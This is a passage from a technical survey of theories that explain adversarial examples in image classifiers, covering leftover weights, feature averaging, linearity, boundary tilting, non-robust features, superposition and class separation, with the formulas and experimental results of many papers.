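*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) extended this argument to networks with m hidden units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the pixel values, replaces the sum with zero if it is negative, and then raises or lowers the score by 1/√m times that value. Gradient descent trains only the units' weights, on images that lie in a flat subspace with d − ℓ dimensions. Training never changes the parts of the weights that are perpendicular to this subspace.

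If k of the units are active (have a positive sum) at an image in the subspace, the slope of the score in the off-data directions is at least

√(kℓ / (2md)),

with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16) over the starting weights. With half the units active and nearly all directions off the data, this is about 0.5. A score of 5 would then vanish within a distance of about 10, if the slope stayed the same along the way.

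Since the slope might not stay the same, Melamed and colleagues also constructed a perturbation that provably works. To attack an image with a positive score, they add up the off-data parts of the weights of all units that lower the score, and subtract those of all units that raise it. Random vectors in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so a step in this direction increases the input of every lowering unit and reduces the input of every raising one. The same direction works for every image with a positive score, and the opposite direction for every image with a negative one. For a score of size N, the L2 size needed is at most

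8√2 · N · (m/k′) · √(d/ℓ),

where k′ is the number of active units that favour the other label.

If a quarter of the units are active and favour the other label, this bound is about 45N. A score of 5 gives 226, which is more than the distance between two photographs, so the constants are too loose to explain imperceptible perturbations. The theorem is more informative about growth with dimension. Scores stop growing at around (log d)², while the length of an image grows like √d, so in high enough dimensions the perturbation becomes tiny relative to the image. The proof also requires ℓ to be at least 32(m − 1) · log(m²d), which limits a network for images with 150,528 values to about 200 hidden units. Melamed and colleagues regard this limit as a weakness of their proof technique.

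In a three-layer network trained on MNIST digits projected onto 32 dimensions, smaller starting weights in the first layer moved the nearest errors further away, both for unrestricted attacks and for attacks confined to directions outside the 32 data dimensions. Attacks confined to the data dimensions succeeded at almost the same distance as before. Leftover starting weights therefore caused much of the fragility in this setting, but removing them left other errors in place.

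### Solutions that gradient descent favours

The trained part of a network can also be fragile. Many settings of the weights fit the same training images, and gradient descent is more likely to reach some of them than others.

In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) studied data that form k round clusters, whose centres are perpendicular to one another and have length √d. Some clusters have the label +1 and the rest −1. A two-layer network with a separate hidden unit for each cluster can be robust on these data. Li and colleagues proved that gradient descent from small starting weights instead finds a solution in which every unit for a class responds to the average of all that class's centres.

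This solution labels new points almost perfectly, because each point contains one whole centre. But an attacker can subtract a little of every centre in the point's own class and add a little of every centre in the other. If both classes have the same number of clusters and we ignore the noise within clusters, these small changes bring the score to zero at an L2 distance of √(d/k). For ten clusters in 3,072 dimensions this is 17.5, while the midpoint between two clusters of different classes is 39 away. Both solutions fit the training labels, because no training point contains a small amount of every centre.

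The proof assumes that d is at least of order k^10, which is unrealistic for images, but Li and colleagues saw the same averaging in experiments with ten clusters in 3,072 dimensions. They also proved that gradient descent learns the separate centres if each training point is labelled with its cluster. Consistent with this, when they trained networks on the ten classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10 and then used them to tell two groups of classes apart, the networks were more robust than ones trained directly on the two groups. Finer labels are at best a partial remedy, though. Salvatore and colleagues report a robust accuracy of 0% at an L-infinity size of 8/255 for a standard CIFAR-10 network, which already had ten labels. Each class may still contain many features that a network averages.

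Even where gradient descent converges to a robust solution, it may do so slowly. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, studied a network with two hidden units and two training points, at −1 and +1 on a line. The most robust boundary is at 0. Gradient descent moves the boundary towards 0, but the remaining distance shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln(t), where t is the number of steps. Halving the distance therefore requires squaring the number of steps, from a thousand to a million and then to a trillion.

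The boundary's position is a fraction whose numerator settles at a constant c that depends on the starting weights. Its denominator is the difference between the two trained weights, which grows only logarithmically because the gradient of the loss shrinks as the fit improves, so the starting weights still influence the boundary long after the network labels both points correctly. Smorodinsky and colleagues argue that larger networks are unlikely to do better. But slow convergence need not make the network very fragile. If c is 1, the boundary is only about 0.07 from the best position after a million steps, so the network already has 93% of the greatest possible robustness.

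### Many small changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed an explanation that depends on neither leftover weights nor a preference of gradient descent. It rests on the same effect as the attack on Schmidt and colleagues' Gaussian model, in which small changes to every coordinate add up. If a linear classifier has n weights with an average absolute size of a, an L-infinity attack of size ε lowers the score by

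ε · a · n.

Changing each of 150,528 pixel values by one brightness level adds up to the same total change as moving about 590 of them from one end of their range to the other. The L-infinity size of the change stays at 1/255 however many pixels there are.

Deep networks are not linear, but engineers build them from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore predicted that changing an image by a single step in a straight line would make a network misclassify it. Their fast gradient sign method computes the slope of the loss once for every pixel value, then moves each value by ε in the direction that increases the loss. On one ImageNet photograph, a step equivalent to a single brightness level changed the label given by GoogLeNet, a large network of the time.

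On MNIST, a much larger step of 0.25 raised the error rate of a linear classifier of 3s and 7s from 1.6% to 99%. A deep network mislabelled 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its answers. A network whose units respond only near particular points mislabelled 55.4%, with an average confidence of 1.2% in its mistakes. These results are good evidence that ordinary networks extrapolate almost linearly away from their training images.

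Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that the score also grows with n, so the perturbation's effect relative to the score need not grow. They enlarged MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 to 200 pixels across and trained a linear classifier at each size. The perturbation needed to fool the classifier on 99% of test digits rose in L2 norm from 4.6 to 31, nearly in proportion to the image width, and looked equally strong to a person at both sizes.

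They also constructed a problem in which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. Each image is 100 by 100 pixels, with random noise in the left half and either solid black or solid white in the right half. The trained classifier ignores the left half and gives every pixel in the right half equal weight. The smallest change that moves an image to the classifier's boundary turns the whole right half grey, and a person would also call the result halfway between the classes.

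Linearity and high dimension are therefore not enough to make a classifier fragile. Extra directions make it more fragile if they add weight without a matching share of the signal. Each new pixel in an enlarged digit adds both weight and signal, whereas the 150,488 untouched directions in the worked example add only weight.

### Tilted boundaries

Tanay and Griffin's own explanation is easiest to picture with a sheet of paper that has dots of one class on the left and dots of the other on the right. A flat boundary can cut the sheet at a right angle, or it can lean until it almost lies on the paper. Both boundaries cross the sheet along the same line, so they label every dot identically, but the dots are much closer to the leaning one. Tilting the boundary by an angle θ from upright multiplies each dot's distance to it by cos θ.

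Real data would also scatter slightly above and below the sheet. Let r be the standard deviation of that scatter divided by the standard deviation across the dividing line, and suppose that both are Gaussian and the boundary passes through the centre of the data. Tanay and Griffin's formula then gives the share of labels that change when an upright boundary leans by θ:

(1/π) · arctan(r · tan θ).

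| Lean from upright | How many times closer the boundary is | Labels changed when r = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 81° | 6.4 | 0.2% |
| 88.9° | 52 | 1.7% |
| 89.9° | 573 | 17% |

The variance off the sheet therefore need not be zero. A boundary can come very close to the data with little effect on test error, as long as its distance from typical points is much larger than the scatter in that direction.

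Something in training must also cause the boundary to tilt. To look for a cause, Tanay and Griffin used a support vector machine, which places a flat boundary with the widest possible gap between the classes. They replaced 5% of the images in the black-and-white problem with pure noise. With a suitable penalty on large weights, the boundary tilted only about 3° from the one that separates the class averages most directly. Without the penalty, it tilted 87° to fit every noise image, and the resulting adversarial perturbations were barely visible.

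On MNIST 3s and 7s, weakening the penalty increased the lean from about 4° to 83°, and test error was lowest between these extremes. With a weak penalty, the weights lay mostly along directions of low variance, but never along directions in which the digits did not vary at all. This differs from the worked example because a support vector machine has no random starting weights that could remain in those directions, and leaning along them does not help it fit the data.

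Weight penalties work only if they measure weights on the right scale. When Tanay and Griffin first rescaled the digits so that all directions had equal variance, the classifier still had a test error of 1.5%, but a perturbation of length around 10^(−18) could flip its labels because the rescaling had hugely magnified the faintest variations. They suggested that deep networks overfit in a similar way, but their experiments establish this only for linear classifiers. Overfitting also does not easily explain why different classifiers make the same errors.

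### The space around the data

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, described the problem in terms of codimension, the number of pixel values minus the intrinsic dimension of the data. A classifier is robust to perturbations of L2 size ε only if it is correct throughout a tube of radius ε around the data. This tube has as many dimensions as the whole image space, though the data itself may have only 40.

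One might hope to secure the tube by training the network to be right inside a ball of radius ε around each training image. For n training images on a k-dimensional surface of volume V, and a small enough ε, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell proved that these balls fill at most a share of about

(2π / (d − k))^(k/2) · ε^k · n / V

of the tube. Suppose the data form a flat 40-dimensional cube in a space of 150,528 dimensions, with training images on a grid just fine enough for the balls to cover the whole cube. The balls then contain every possible image, but less than 10^(−67) of the tube around them.

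This happens because nearly all of a high-dimensional tube's volume lies close to its outer edge, so a typical point in the tube is almost ε from the data. The point's squared distance to the nearest training image is its squared distance off the data plus its squared distance along the data, so even a small distance along the data puts it outside every ball.

A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training image, does better. If the data are flat, moving straight off the surface adds the same amount to the squared distance from every training image on it, so the closest image doesn't change. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell proved that, for two parallel flat classes, guaranteeing robustness through balls around the training images takes at least 2^(k/2) times as many images as the nearest-neighbour classifier needs, or about a million times as many when k is 40.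 High codimension therefore does not make every learning method fragile, but for photographs even the nearest-neighbour guarantee would require an impossibly dense sample.

Networks do not behave arbitrarily outside the small balls around their training images. New photographs lie far outside such balls, yet ordinary networks label most of them correctly. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Schmidt and colleagues also kept a robust accuracy of 47% on test images. The theorem about balls shows how little adversarial training would guarantee if networks did behave arbitrarily outside them. Because the balls' volume is tiny, training on them does not determine how a network behaves in the rest of the tube, but this does not show that the network makes errors there.

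### Images that vary a little in every direction

Real images do not lie exactly in a flat subspace. Melamed and colleagues report that 98 of the 3,072 directions of CIFAR-10 account for 90% of the variance and 216 for 95%, but the images still vary slightly in the others. Even slight variation along a direction allows gradient descent to change the network's weights in that direction.

How far it acts depends on the length of training. For a linear classifier trained to minimise squared error on centred images, the influence of the starting weight along a direction of variance v shrinks after T steps to a share of about

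e^(−ηvT).

If CIFAR-10 pixel values have a standard deviation of about 0.25, the variances in all directions add up to about 192. According to Prach and Lampert, the 1,024 directions with the least variance together hold 0.02% of this total, or about 0.00004 each. With a step size of 0.01 and 100,000 steps, the weights in these directions keep about 96% of their starting values. These weights typically shift the score of a real image by only about 0.003. Yet a perturbation of L2 size 1.8 along them shifts the score by 1, which takes an image from its target score to the boundary. Under the same assumption, the L2 distance between two CIFAR-10 images is typically about 20.

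The leftover-weights argument therefore still holds when the variance v is small but not zero, provided that v is well below 1/(ηT). Longer training and weight decay weaken the argument, as would any training method that takes larger steps in low-variance directions.

Curvature is a more serious difficulty. If the set of photographs is curved, a direction that leads off the data at one image may run along the data at another, so training on the second image changes weights that training on the first does not. Melamed and colleagues leave curved data as an open problem. Convolutional networks raise a similar doubt, because they apply the same small filters at every position. A filter that covers 3 by 3 pixels in three colours has only 27 weights, and small patches of photographs vary in all 27 directions, though only slightly in some. Daniely's result covers convolutional networks only before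 training, and nobody has shown how much of their initial fragility remains afterwards.

Measurements on trained networks fit the view that training leaves most directions unconstrained. Salvatore and colleagues generated images that a standard CIFAR-10 network assigns to one class with at least 90% confidence, and found that they vary substantially along about 3,060 of the 3,072 directions. By the same measure, natural images of a class vary along about ten. However, a network may ignore most directions, so this variation does not by itself show that the network is fragile. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) reports that damaging perturbations lie mostly in a small subspace, which can be computed from the trained weights. Removing that part of the perturbations cut their success rate from 28.01% to 9.20%, while removing a random subspace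 of the same dimension cut it only to 25.42%.

### Why leftover weights do not explain shared errors

In the worked example, a second classifier with different random starting weights would have its own vector of untouched weights, in a direction unrelated to u, so the perturbation that fools the first classifier would hardly affect the second. Melamed and colleagues found a single direction that fools one network on many images, but that direction also depends on the network's starting weights.

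Real perturbations carry over between networks far better than this. Goodfellow and colleagues trained twelve networks on MNIST from different random starts and combined their outputs. Perturbations of L-infinity size 0.25 designed against all twelve gave the combined classifier an error rate of 91.1%, and perturbations designed against only one gave it an error rate of 87.9%. If leftover weights were the main cause, the other eleven networks should have outvoted the one under attack.

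Part of a perturbation may still be specific to one network. *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (2026) attributes failed transfer between networks to the parts of perturbations that lie off the data manifold, and proposes an attack that suppresses them. If this is right, the weights that training leaves unconstrained help explain why some attacks do not transfer.

Trained weights are a better candidate explanation for the errors that different networks share. Two samples from the same clusters have nearly the same averages, so two networks that average features in the way Li and colleagues describe would be open to the same attack. Goodfellow and colleagues similarly suggested that networks resemble the linear classifier for their task, which is much the same whichever large sample it is trained on. In their test, a linear classifier usually chose the same wrong label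 as a deep network when both were wrong, but a network with units that respond only near particular points did so just 54.3% of the time. Linear behaviour therefore explains some of the agreement, but not which patterns in the images the shared weights pick up.

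## The view that networks rely on faint patterns that do predict the label

If networks with different starting weights and different training images make the same errors, the cause may lie in the images themselves. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that photographs contain patterns that people cannot see but that predict the label on both training images and new ones. A network trained only for accuracy learns to use these patterns, and a tiny perturbation can reverse them. On this view, the patterns that help the network generalise also make it fragile.

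### Useful and robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define their terms for two classes, with labels y of +1 and −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled so that it has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data distribution. It is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ,

where E is the average over the data distribution. It is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above zero, if it still predicts the label after the worst allowed perturbation δ of each image:

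E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ.

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition with ρ clearly above zero, but the worst perturbations push its average below zero, so it points to the wrong label.

For example, suppose f measures an image's position along a single direction, in units of the standard deviation s of images along that direction. An L2 perturbation of size ε can lower y · f(x) by ε/s on every image, so the average of y · f(x) drops from ρ to ρ − ε/s. Since ρ cannot exceed 1, no such feature stays useful once ε is larger than s. In the 1,024 faintest directions of CIFAR-10, which Prach and Lampert found to be predictive on their own, s is only about 0.006.

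Ordinary training does not distinguish between robust and non-robust features. In the simplest loss that Ilyas and colleagues consider, the derivative with respect to each feature's weight is −E[ y · f(x) ], the negative of the feature's usefulness. Training therefore raises the weight at a rate that depends on how well the feature predicts the label, regardless of how easily a perturbation can reverse that prediction.

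They also analyse two Gaussian classes centred at μ and −μ. If the noise in each coordinate is independent, the most accurate classifier gives coordinate j a weight of μ_j/σ_j², where σ_j is the standard deviation of its noise. A strong coordinate with μ_j = 1 and σ_j = 1 then gets a weight of 1, while a faint one with μ_j = 0.01 and σ_j = 0.005 gets a weight of 400.

| Classifier | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under L2 perturbations of size 0.02 |
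|---|---|---|
| Strong coordinate only | 84.1% | 83.6% |
| Both coordinates, best weights | 98.7% | 9.0% |

No classifier is more accurate on these data than the second, and more data would not make it less fragile. The training succeeded, and the faint coordinate does predict the label.

### The relabelling experiment

To test whether real images contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which almost every label looks wrong to a person:

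1. They trained an ordinary network, a ResNet50, on CIFAR-10.
2. They chose a target class for each training image. In one version the target was random. In the other it was always the next class on the list, so that every cat became a "deer".
3. They searched for an L2 perturbation of at most 0.5 that made the network give the target class. This is about a fortieth of the typical distance between two CIFAR-10 images.
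4. They saved the altered image with the target class as its label.
5. They trained a new network on the altered images alone, in the ordinary way.
6. They tested the new network on unaltered test images with their true labels.

They repeated the experiment with perturbations of up to 3 on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of the ImageNet classes into nine broad categories.

| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
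|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, next class as target | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet figures are harder to judge, because 118 of the 203 classes behind the nine categories are dogs. The CIFAR-10 networks also scored 55% and 44% on a test set that other researchers collected later, so the result does not depend on one much-used test set.

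The version with random targets is the weaker evidence. A perturbation can slightly strengthen a visible pattern of the target class, and a network can learn from that small addition because the rest of the picture is unrelated to the random label. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) measured this effect with ten features that provably withstand L2 perturbations of 0.25. A linear classifier trained on these features alone, with the random targets as labels, reached 23.5% accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images. With the next class as the target, it reached 6.8%, which is below chance.

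In the second version, the visible content consistently points to the wrong label, so a network that learned only from that content would call cats deer and score close to zero. The new network gave the true label for 43.7% of test images and the next class for only 16.2%. When Ilyas and colleagues made the perturbations against an adversarially trained network instead, these figures were 5.8% and 65.5%. Perturbations against the ordinary network therefore carried information about the true classes strong enough to compete with the visible content.

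The result also rules out an explanation that the formal definitions allow. Adding the leftover weights from the previous section, which contribute nothing on real images, to a visible feature produces a feature that counts as useful and non-robust, although its fragile part predicts nothing. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, calls the definition vacuous for this kind of reason. But if the perturbations had changed only the leftover part, the new network could have used only the visible content to classify ordinary images, and would have labelled cats as deer.

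The relevant measure here is accuracy on unaltered images. *Adversarial Noises Are Linearly Separable for (Nearly) Random Neural Networks* proves that a linear classifier can sort one-step perturbations by label when they are made against a network with nearly random weights, so a network's success in fitting the altered training images would show very little.

Another objection is that the new network merely copies the first one. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) replies that the experiment also works when the two networks have different designs, so the second cannot be copying the first one's weights. The second network may well be copying features, but it would not generalise if those features did not.

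A linear classifier shows how perturbations can carry such information. Suppose its weights are the sum of all training images, each multiplied by its label. The most damaging perturbation points along those weights, so it is a faint copy of the images of the target class minus those of the other class. If we perturb each image toward a randomly chosen class, label it as that class, and train a second classifier in the same way, the original images largely cancel out and the faint copies add up. *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* proves a similar result for wide two-layer networks and any data distribution. An earlier proof, in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, required the training images to be perpendicular to one another, but it applied even to perturbations that change only a few pixels.

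### A training set without the faint patterns

If faint patterns cause fragility, removing them from the training images should make an ordinary network more robust. To test this, Ilyas and colleagues recorded how the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network responded to each CIFAR-10 training image. For each one, they altered a different, randomly chosen image until it produced the same response, then gave it the label of the image whose response it matched. Any pattern the adversarially trained network ignores should then be unrelated to the label. As a control, they built a second set from an ordinary network's responses.

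| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack, L2 size 0.25 | Accuracy under attack, L2 size 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, set built from the robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, set built from the ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0% |

Changing only the images therefore produced a fairly robust network with a training method that normally produces a fragile one. This is strong evidence that the training set affects robustness, but most of the robustness at size 0.5 was lost. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, repeated the test with AutoAttack, a combination of several attacks, and found about 19% robust accuracy at size 0.5. Without the usual random flips and crops of the training images, it was 8%. Under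 L-infinity perturbations of 4/255, it was about 12% even with flips and crops. Either the construction leaves some faint patterns in the images, or networks also have weaknesses that do not come from such patterns.

### Shared errors, and perturbations that carry no signal

A pattern that belongs to the data distribution appears in every large sample from it. Networks trained on separate halves of MNIST would therefore learn many of the same faint patterns, and a perturbation that reverses one of these patterns would mislead both networks. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five network designs on the CIFAR-10 images they had perturbed towards the next class. The better a design learned from these images, the more often the original ResNet50's adversarial examples fooled an ordinarily trained network of that design.

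Nakkiran showed that other adversarial examples carry no such pattern. The method attacks one network while penalising any effect on ten others, which Nakkiran had trained on the same images from different random starts. At each step it lowers

loss of the target network on the wrong class + average loss of the ten others on the true class.

Nakkiran then tested the perturbations on a newly trained network that was not used in the search, and repeated the relabelling experiment with the next class as the target. The perturbation size was 8/255 in L-infinity and 2.5 in L2.

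| Attack | Success on the target network | Success on a new network | After relabelling: test images given the true label | After relabelling: test images given the next class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, L-infinity | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, L-infinity | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Standard, L2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, L2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

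Nakkiran's perturbations fooled the target network almost every time but rarely fooled other networks, and a new network trained on them learned nothing about the true classes. This is what the leftover-weights account predicts. In their reply, Engstrom and colleagues accept that such "bugs" exist and say they did not mean to claim that every adversarial example comes from a useful feature. They add that the new results strengthen the link between the errors networks share and patterns that do predict the label, since the perturbations that do not transfer are also the ones from which a new network learns nothing about the true classes.

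The relabelling experiment shows that standard attacks often produce perturbations with real signal in them, but not that all perturbations carry signal or how much of a typical one is signal. An accuracy of 43.7% doesn't mean that useful patterns cause 43.7% of the fragility, because a network can learn a great deal from a small amount of signal in each of 50,000 images. Nakkiran's success rates suggest that avoiding the patterns other networks use would still leave errors within 8/255 of almost every image. But they were measured at a fixed perturbation size, so they don't show which kind of error lies closest.

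Nakkiran also built a dataset with no faint patterns. Each image is entirely black or entirely white (pixel values of −1 or +1), with random noise of up to 0.1 on every pixel and a 10% chance of a wrong label. A simple linear classifier can withstand L-infinity perturbations of up to 0.9. After a ResNet18 had fitted 10,000 such images almost perfectly, a perturbation of 0.01 changed its classification of nearly every test image. The same network was robust after a single pass through the data, before it had fitted the wrong labels. Sanyal and colleagues propose that, even without faint patterns, ordinary training can also make networks less robust by favouring simple decision boundaries where a more complex one would be more robust.

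### Whether the patterns help other kinds of training

Li and colleagues doubt that the faint patterns should count as features. They argue that a truly useful pattern should help with many learning tasks, as shapes and colours do, and tested this with three methods that use no labels. Contrastive learning trains a network to recognise two altered versions of the same picture, masked-image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches, and diffusion trains it to remove noise. They used each method to train networks on images that carry only the features an ordinary classifier uses, then fitted a linear classifier to what the networks had learned. They report each accuracy as a share of what the same method achieves with natural images.

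On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the share was 65% for ordinary training with labels but only 14% for diffusion and 7% for contrastive learning. On images built from a robust network's features, all three methods reached between 78% and 88%. Patterns also transferred poorly in the opposite direction. On CIFAR-10, patterns taken from a contrastive network brought another contrastive network to 60% accuracy but an ordinary classifier to 19%.

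This is a stricter test than the original claim requires. A faint pattern can predict the label perfectly and still not help to fill in a missing patch, in which case training without labels does not encourage a network to keep it. The patterns are still real in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues, but the results limit their explanation of shared errors. Li and colleagues found that adversarial examples transfer well between ordinary classifiers of different designs but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when the design is the same, so networks evidently share errors because they share both the data and the task.

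Part of the poor transfer may come from how the researchers built the attacks. Attacking the contrastive objective lowered classification accuracy only from 78.5% to 70.3%. A simpler attack pushed the network's internal representation away from that of the original image, and it lowered accuracy to 33.2%. Attacking the classifier directly lowered it to 0.8%.

### Superposition

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, look for the cause in how a network stores features. A layer with d units has only d perpendicular directions, but it can store many more features if their directions overlap slightly, an arrangement called superposition. The overlaps seldom matter because most features are absent from most images.

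If feature i has strength a_i and a direction v_i of length 1, then reading off feature j gives

a_j + Σ a_i · (v_i · v_j), summed over all other features i.

This sum, called interference, is small on ordinary images, but an attacker can increase it by changing many features a little, each in the direction that adds to the error. Suppose 100 features are spread evenly over 20 dimensions. The squared overlaps with any one feature, including its overlap of 1 with itself, then add up to 100/20 = 5. The worst change to all the features therefore moves that feature's reading √5, or about 2.2, times as far as a change of the same L2 length to that feature alone.

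Gorton and Lewis trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 units and reconstruct them. When the features were rarer, the networks stored more of them and became more vulnerable to adversarial attacks, apart from a dip in vulnerability where features sat in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced the number of features stored. In one comparison, features overlapped about twice as much on average in an ordinary network as in a robust one.

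The evidence is less direct for a real network such as ResNet18, because nobody knows its full list of features. Gorton and Lewis therefore trained sparse autoencoders, which approximate a layer's activity using a few features at a time. The autoencoders made smaller errors on adversarially trained networks, which suggests that features overlap less in those networks. In the last stage of the network, ordinary images activated 126 autoencoder features on average, and images altered by a many-step attack activated 351. However, images altered by a single-step attack activated only 128, so adversarial examples do not always activate many more features.

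The two accounts differ on what would remove the fragility. Ilyas and colleagues argue that a pattern is brittle because it is faint in the images, so any network that uses it is vulnerable. If superposition is the cause, the same feature can be robust in a network that gives it its own direction and brittle in one that does not. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues tested this on an artificial task in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025). Each input lists amounts of evidence for several classes, and the right label is the class with the largest total, so they could recalculate the right label after every perturbation. When the network had fewer dimensions than classes, attacks succeeded, and their directions closely matched those predicted from the overlaps. When it had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

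Superposition offers another explanation for why different networks make the same errors. Networks tend to represent features that often occur together in directions that interfere little with each other, so correlations in the data determine how the features are arranged. In Stevinson and colleagues' task, 5% of attacks transferred between networks when the inputs were independent, compared with 98% when correlations forced every network into nearly the same arrangement.

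Gorton and Lewis suggest that the relabelling experiment works because perturbations are made of interfering combinations of useful features, though they did not test this. If they are right, both accounts predict the experiment's result, and only an experiment that changes the overlaps between features while keeping the images the same could distinguish the two accounts. Gorton and Lewis know of no way to do this in a full-sized network.

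Stevinson and colleagues came closest by narrowing the last layer of image classifiers. When the layer had two dimensions for the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the overlaps between class directions predicted how a perturbation would affect the other classes' scores, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation was 0.16. Ordinary CIFAR-10 networks have room for all ten class directions but are still extremely fragile, so overlap between the classes cannot be the main cause of their fragility. If superposition is responsible, the overlaps must be among the unnamed features in earlier layers, where researchers can so far measure them only indirectly.

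## Whether an accurate and smooth classifier exists for real images

If every accurate classifier of photographs has to change steeply near most of them, the fragility comes from the task, and no training method can remove it. Otherwise, some classifier is both accurate and smooth, and the fragility comes from how networks learn. The proposed explanations disagree on this. The theorem of Prach and Lampert and the law of robustness both concern tasks where a smooth classifier exists but is hard to learn or needs a larger network. According to the strongest form of the geometric view, no such classifier can exist unless the classes are localised. In the Gaussian example of Ilyas and colleagues, the most accurate classifier has to be fragile, because the two classes overlap and only the faint coordinate separates them well. Whether an accurate and smooth classifier exists for real images therefore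 depends largely on whether their classes overlap or nearly touch.

### Distances between classes

A classifier that is right under every perturbation of size up to ε needs images of different classes to be more than 2ε apart. If two were closer, the point halfway between them would need both labels. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked this separation in four datasets. For each training and test image, they used L-infinity distance to find the nearest training image with a different label. As a control, they repeated the search after giving the images random labels.

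| Dataset | Usual perturbation size ε | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training | Smallest distance, training to training, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.231 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.125 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.012 |
| Restricted ImageNet, at 64 by 64 pixels | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0 |

With the true labels, every distance is more than 2ε, except for a few images that Yang and colleagues had to set aside. In SVHN, one picture appears twice, labelled once as 1 and once as 5, and another is plainly mislabelled. In Restricted ImageNet, three photographs each appear twice, once labelled as a cat and once as a dog, and two more images are very noisy.

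Yang and colleagues conclude that accuracy and robustness do not conflict on these datasets. This is right for the images in the datasets, but the random-label control shows that it implies little about other images. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the distances exceed 2ε even with random labels, which no classifier could predict on new images. The average distance on CIFAR-10 is almost the same with true labels (0.479) as with random ones (0.476). Images in a sparse sample are far apart whatever their labels, and an L-infinity distance is large whenever a single pixel value differs a lot. Yang and colleagues note that their measurements do not guarantee perfect accuracy and robustness on the data-generating distribution, but they argue that close pairs from different classes must at least be rare, since they found none between the test and training sets.

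### A classifier built from distances

If the classes really are separated, an accurate and smooth classifier is easy to write down. Let A and B be the sets of all possible images in two classes, and suppose that every image in A is at least 2r from every image in B. Let dist(x, A) be the distance from an image x to the closest member of A. Define

f(x) = [ dist(x, B) − dist(x, A) ] / (2r),

and label x as A if f(x) is positive and as B if it is negative.

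Moving x by a distance t changes each of the two distances by at most t, so f changes by at most 2t/(2r) = t/r, and its Lipschitz constant is at most 1/r. For an image in A, dist(x, A) is zero and dist(x, B) is at least 2r, so f(x) is at least 1. A perturbation smaller than r lowers f by less than 1, so f stays positive. The same argument works for B with the signs reversed, so the classifier has 100% robust accuracy for every perturbation smaller than r. With more than two classes, the classifier returns the nearest class.

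For CIFAR-10, a separation of 0.212 would give r = 0.106, or about 27/255, which is more than three times the usual perturbation size. The shape of the classes doesn't affect how smooth f is, even if they wind around each other like two spirals.

However, the formula uses every possible image of each class, including photographs nobody has taken yet. It proves that a classifier exists but gives no way of learning one. If we replace A and B with the training images, we get the nearest-neighbour classifier, which for photographs would need an impossibly large sample. According to *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020), even a robust linear classifier can need a number of examples proportional to the dimension when the classes are separated, although a slightly wider gap between them removes this requirement.

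Yang and colleagues also checked that ordinary network designs can represent such a function by training networks on the test images as well. On CIFAR-10, these networks had 99.99% robust accuracy on the test images, measured with attacks of L-infinity size 0.031. The same training method reached about 42% without the test images. Like Prach and Lampert's experiments, this suggests that networks for CIFAR-10 have enough parameters. But the networks had memorised the test images, so the result does not show how they would classify new ones.

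### Perfect test scores with and without stability

Even when a robust network exists, test error may not help to find it. *The Boundaries of Verifiable Accuracy, Robustness, and Generalisation in Deep Learning* (Bastounis, Gorban and colleagues, 2023) proves that two networks of the same design can both label every training and test point correctly while one is unstable near almost half of the points and the other is stable near all of them. This holds for a large family of data distributions with well-separated classes. With 60,000 points, the probability that the first network is unstable near at least 49% of them is above 99.999%.

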